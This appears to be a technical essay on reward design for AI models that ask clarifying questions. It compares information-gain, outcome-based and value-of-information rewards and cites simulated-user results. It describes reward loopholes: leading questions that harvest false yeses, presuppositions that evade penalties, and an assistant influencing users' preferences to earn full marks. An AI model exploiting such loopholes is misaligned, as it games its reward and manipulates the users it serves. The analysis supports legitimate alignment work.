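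Deleting only the reply creates another possible loophole, because the question stays in both versions. Suppose the right year is 2018. After "Which year?", the frozen model might give the 2018 figure a probability of 0.5 without the reply and 0.97 with it, so the reward is 0.66 nats. "You mean 2019, right?" might by itself lower that probability to 0.3. If the user then says "No, 2018", the probability rises to 0.97 and the reward is 1.17 nats. A wrong guess could therefore get a higher reward than a neutral question whenever the user corrects it. Deleting the question along with the reply would close this loophole.

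The results with different simulated users show how the reward responds to unreliable answers:

| Simulated user | F1, all questions | F1 after a clarifying question | Ambiguous questions on which the assistant asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.783 | 0.752 | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.677 | 0.536 | 46.2% |

The 3-billion-parameter model's replies fitted the intent in only one of the eight hand-checked cases. For example, when the assistant asked which expense the user meant, the model, as the user, answered "research and development" although the intended expense was selling and administrative costs. These errors didn't inflate the reward. The assistant asked about half as often, which is a sensible response to a user whose answers are usually wrong.

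The published examples are wrong answers to open questions, though, so they don't show how CIGAsk handles false yeses. The simulated user's prompt tells it to answer only what the assistant asks and to push back on vague questions, but the prompt has no rule for wrong guesses. The trained assistant does sometimes name a candidate. On one trivia question, it asked whether the user meant a gangster due for release from Alcatraz in November 1939.

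### Scoring the finished task

A simpler option is to ignore the conversation and reward only the result. With four equally likely intents and no questions, the assistant picks the right one 25 per cent of the time. The neutral question leaves two candidates, so success rises to 50 per cent. After the leading question, the assistant picks A on a yes and one of the other three on a no, so its chance of success is

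0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − α) / 3 = 0.5 − 0.25α.

False agreement can only lower the reward. With a truthful user, the leading question is as good as the neutral one, but at α = 0.5 it leads to success 37.5 per cent of the time, and at α = 1 it is no better than not asking.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) subtracts a fixed penalty per question from the accuracy of the final answer, so a question raises the reward only if it improves accuracy by more than the penalty. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives one point for identifying the hidden intent, then subtracts penalties for the amount of text the assistant generates and for faults such as irrelevant questions and asking again once the intent is clear. K2-Think V2 found the right intent 74.5 per cent of the time but scored −4.24, mostly because of the amount of text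 it generated, while GPT-4.1 succeeded 79.3 per cent of the time and scored 0.66.

Their test can't show whether an assistant leads the user. A program reduces each question to its topic, such as "gender", and a cooperative simulated user then supplies the true value. This prevents the simulated user from wrongly saying yes, but "Was it the woman?" and "Was it the man or the woman?" would presumably get the same reply and the same score.

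Rewarding only the result also gives slow feedback, because one score covers every question in the conversation. Reliably distinguishing a 37.5 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent success rate takes about 240 conversations with each kind of question.

### Charging for accepted false proposals

A developer who wants a reward for each question can keep the apparent information gain and subtract a penalty whenever the user accepts a false proposal. In the four-intent example, a false yes earns 2 bits and an honest no earns 0.415, so a penalty of 1.585 bits cancels the difference. The leading question then earns 0.81 bits on average, whatever α is. With a larger penalty, the average reward falls as α rises.

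The penalty should apply only when the user accepts the wrong guess. If the user rejects it, the question has revealed the mistake, and a penalty would discourage the assistant from checking.

This method depends on recognizing every false proposal, which a program can do fairly easily when the simulator keeps its intent in a table. If the program misses presuppositions, training will favour replacing "A table for two, right?" with "What time should I book the table for two?", which presupposes the same guess. An assistant that books for two without asking incurs no penalty, so the reward also has to depend on the finished task.

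*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) applies a similar safeguard to permissions. A fixed program decides whether the simulated user approves, declines or defers each request before a language model writes the reply. The environment checks the assistant's actions against the recorded decision, so an overly agreeable reply can't authorise anything. A developer could handle a guess about party size the same way, by disregarding any yes that contradicts the recorded answer.

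The table compares these rewards for the leading question in the four-intent example. All but the last row are in bits.

| Reward | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with every yes at face value | 0.81 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain corrected with the true rate | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gain corrected with an assumed rate of 10% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
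| Face-value gain minus 2 bits per accepted false proposal | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Probability of the true intent, with CIGAsk's limits | 0.80 | 0.37 | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| Chance of the right final choice | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

### Valuing a question by the decision it improves

REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, estimates how much the answer to a question would improve the assistant's decision. It chooses questions during a conversation and requires no training, but a developer could use the same calculation as a reward.

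In the question-answering experiments, a language model lists five possible intents and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then proposes five questions. For each question, REVOIR simulates a reply under every intent and estimates how good the assistant's final answer would be after that reply. It subtracts a penalty for long messages, and asks the best question only if that question scores higher than answering immediately.

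In the four-intent example, the neutral question improves the chance of a right choice by 0.25, and the leading question improves it by 0.25 − 0.25α. Information gain is a special case of this calculation, in which the only goal is to become certain. The researchers tested it as a rival method called REIGN. With a small Llama model and users who could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR's best setting scored 0.569 out of 1 with 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation, while REIGN's best setting scored 0.577 with 6.9. On household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences when it had examples of other users. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

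REVOIR relies on its own model of how users answer. If that model assumes users are always truthful, but the real rate of false acceptance is 50 per cent, REVOIR values the leading question at 0.25 instead of 0.125. The researchers tested such a mismatch by having simulated users give replies such as "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time. REVOIR still did well, but a false acceptance is misleading, not just uninformative like these replies.

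The researchers also checked their simulated user against people, who read 89 conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The simulated user had accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people rejected, and rejected 10 of the 74 that people accepted. The researchers conclude that it errs towards continuing the conversation, because it wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted. But it wrongly accepted 47 per cent of the bad answers and wrongly rejected only 14 per cent of the good ones. With only 15 bad answers, the true rate of wrong acceptance could be anywhere from 25 to 70 per cent, but even at 25 per cent the simulated user's approval would be a poor reward. The researchers avoid this problem in their experiments by scoring answers against a reference.

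### Extra details and unfinished preferences

None of the corrections for false yeses prevents over-disclosure, because the extra details are true. If the simulated user reveals everything when asked "Anything else?", a penalty for each question even makes asking only that vague question the best strategy.

One remedy is to credit a question only for the details it asked about. If the assistant asks for a date and the user supplies a date and a colour, only the date counts. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* also gives no new credit when the assistant asks about the same detail again.

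Another remedy is to estimate a question's value before the user replies. REVOIR bases its estimate on expected replies, so an unexpected disclosure doesn't make a vague question look good, provided the expected replies don't reveal too much themselves. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests assistants on planning problems with missing facts and uses an optimization program to calculate whether each question was worth asking. Its simulated user answers only questions about a specific object.

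Preferences that are still forming are harder to handle, because most of these rewards compare the assistant's beliefs or actions with a fixed record. If the user has no view on seating, the record should show that, and the assistant should get no reward for becoming certain that the user wants the terrace. But people sometimes need a suggestion before they can form a view. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked about ten features each. Participants could answer or request examples or an explanation, and all of them requested help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and 75 per cent after an explanation.

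When a user with no neckline in mind picks one of three that the assistant shows, they accept a proposal that their original intent didn't support. If the reward penalized every such acceptance, the assistant would learn to keep asking questions that the user can't answer. The penalty should therefore not apply when the user has no settled view and the assistant offers real alternatives. The user's choice may still depend on which three necklines the assistant showed.

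In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) reward an assistant for helping users form preferences. Their simulated user has a tree of intents that runs from general to specific, such as "an animal", then "a pet", then "a cat". The user can't express a specific intent until the assistant asks about it, shows an example of it, or comes close often enough. The assistant earns one point for each newly discovered intent, minus a penalty for long replies. In a trial with 75 people, the trained assistants increased satisfaction and shortened the task.

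The designers fix the tree in advance, so persuading the user to want something outside it earns no points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with no direction at all, which gives the assistant more influence over what they come to want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common training methods can reward an assistant for exerting that influence. In the restaurant example, an assistant could talk the user into sitting on the terrace and then earn full marks for booking it. To prevent this, the designers have to decide beforehand which preferences each piece of information would lead the user to form, and score the assistant against those preferences.

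### When a confirmation question is worth asking

Suppose the user has mentioned three friends, the assistant is 95 per cent sure that the table is for four, and the restaurant takes a non-refundable deposit of £100. Answering "That's four people, right?" takes the user a moment, which might be worth 50p. With a truthful user, the question saves an average of 0.05 × £100 = £5. If the user accepts half of all false proposals, the question saves £2.50, which is still well above 50p, so it is worth asking. If the user can change the booking later for £1, the question saves at most 5p, so the assistant should book without asking.

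Information gain measures this benefit badly because it ignores the stakes. A truthful reply here gives 0.29 bits whether the deposit is £100 or nothing, while a question about two equally likely seating preferences gives 1 bit even if the user barely cares. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead weigh the expected improvement in the decision against the user's effort. In one of their tests, correctly guessing an animal was worth 1 point and correctly diagnosing a disease was worth 10. Across four kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

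An answer can also matter without changing what the assistant believes. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats a change in what the user has authorised as a separate source of value. For example, an assistant may know which flight the user wants to cancel and still need permission to cancel it. A reward for reducing uncertainty gives no credit for asking permission, and Ta and colleagues' penalty for redundant questions could apply to it, though they note that high-stakes uses may call for extra confirmation.

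A blanket penalty on yes/no questions would therefore be a mistake. It would discourage the check before a £100 deposit. It would also penalise "Is it one of A and B?", which yields one bit of information when there are four equally likely intents, the most any yes/no question can yield. And it would miss leading questions that aren't yes/no, such as "What time should I book the table for two?" Dong and colleagues restrict their assistant to yes/no and multiple-choice questions because it can calculate the value of a question only when the possible answers are limited.

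Whether a question checks a belief or plants one depends on the evidence the assistant had before asking. A frozen model can estimate how likely the candidate is, using only the conversation before the question. The estimate is 0.95 for the party of four and 0.25 for A in the four-intent example. If the user accepts half of all false proposals, the first question leads to a false acceptance 2.5 per cent of the time and the second 37.5 per cent. A fixed penalty per false acceptance therefore gives the unsupported guess an expected penalty 15 times as large. Checking a well-supported belief can still be worthwhile for the assistant, as long as the reward for the finished task reflects how much harm a mistake would do.

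An assistant could still create false evidence by asking "A table for two, right?" early on and getting a false yes. That yes would make a party of two look well supported when the assistant later asks the user to confirm it. The frozen model therefore has to discount earlier yeses as well, and give full weight only to details the user supplied without the assistant suggesting them.
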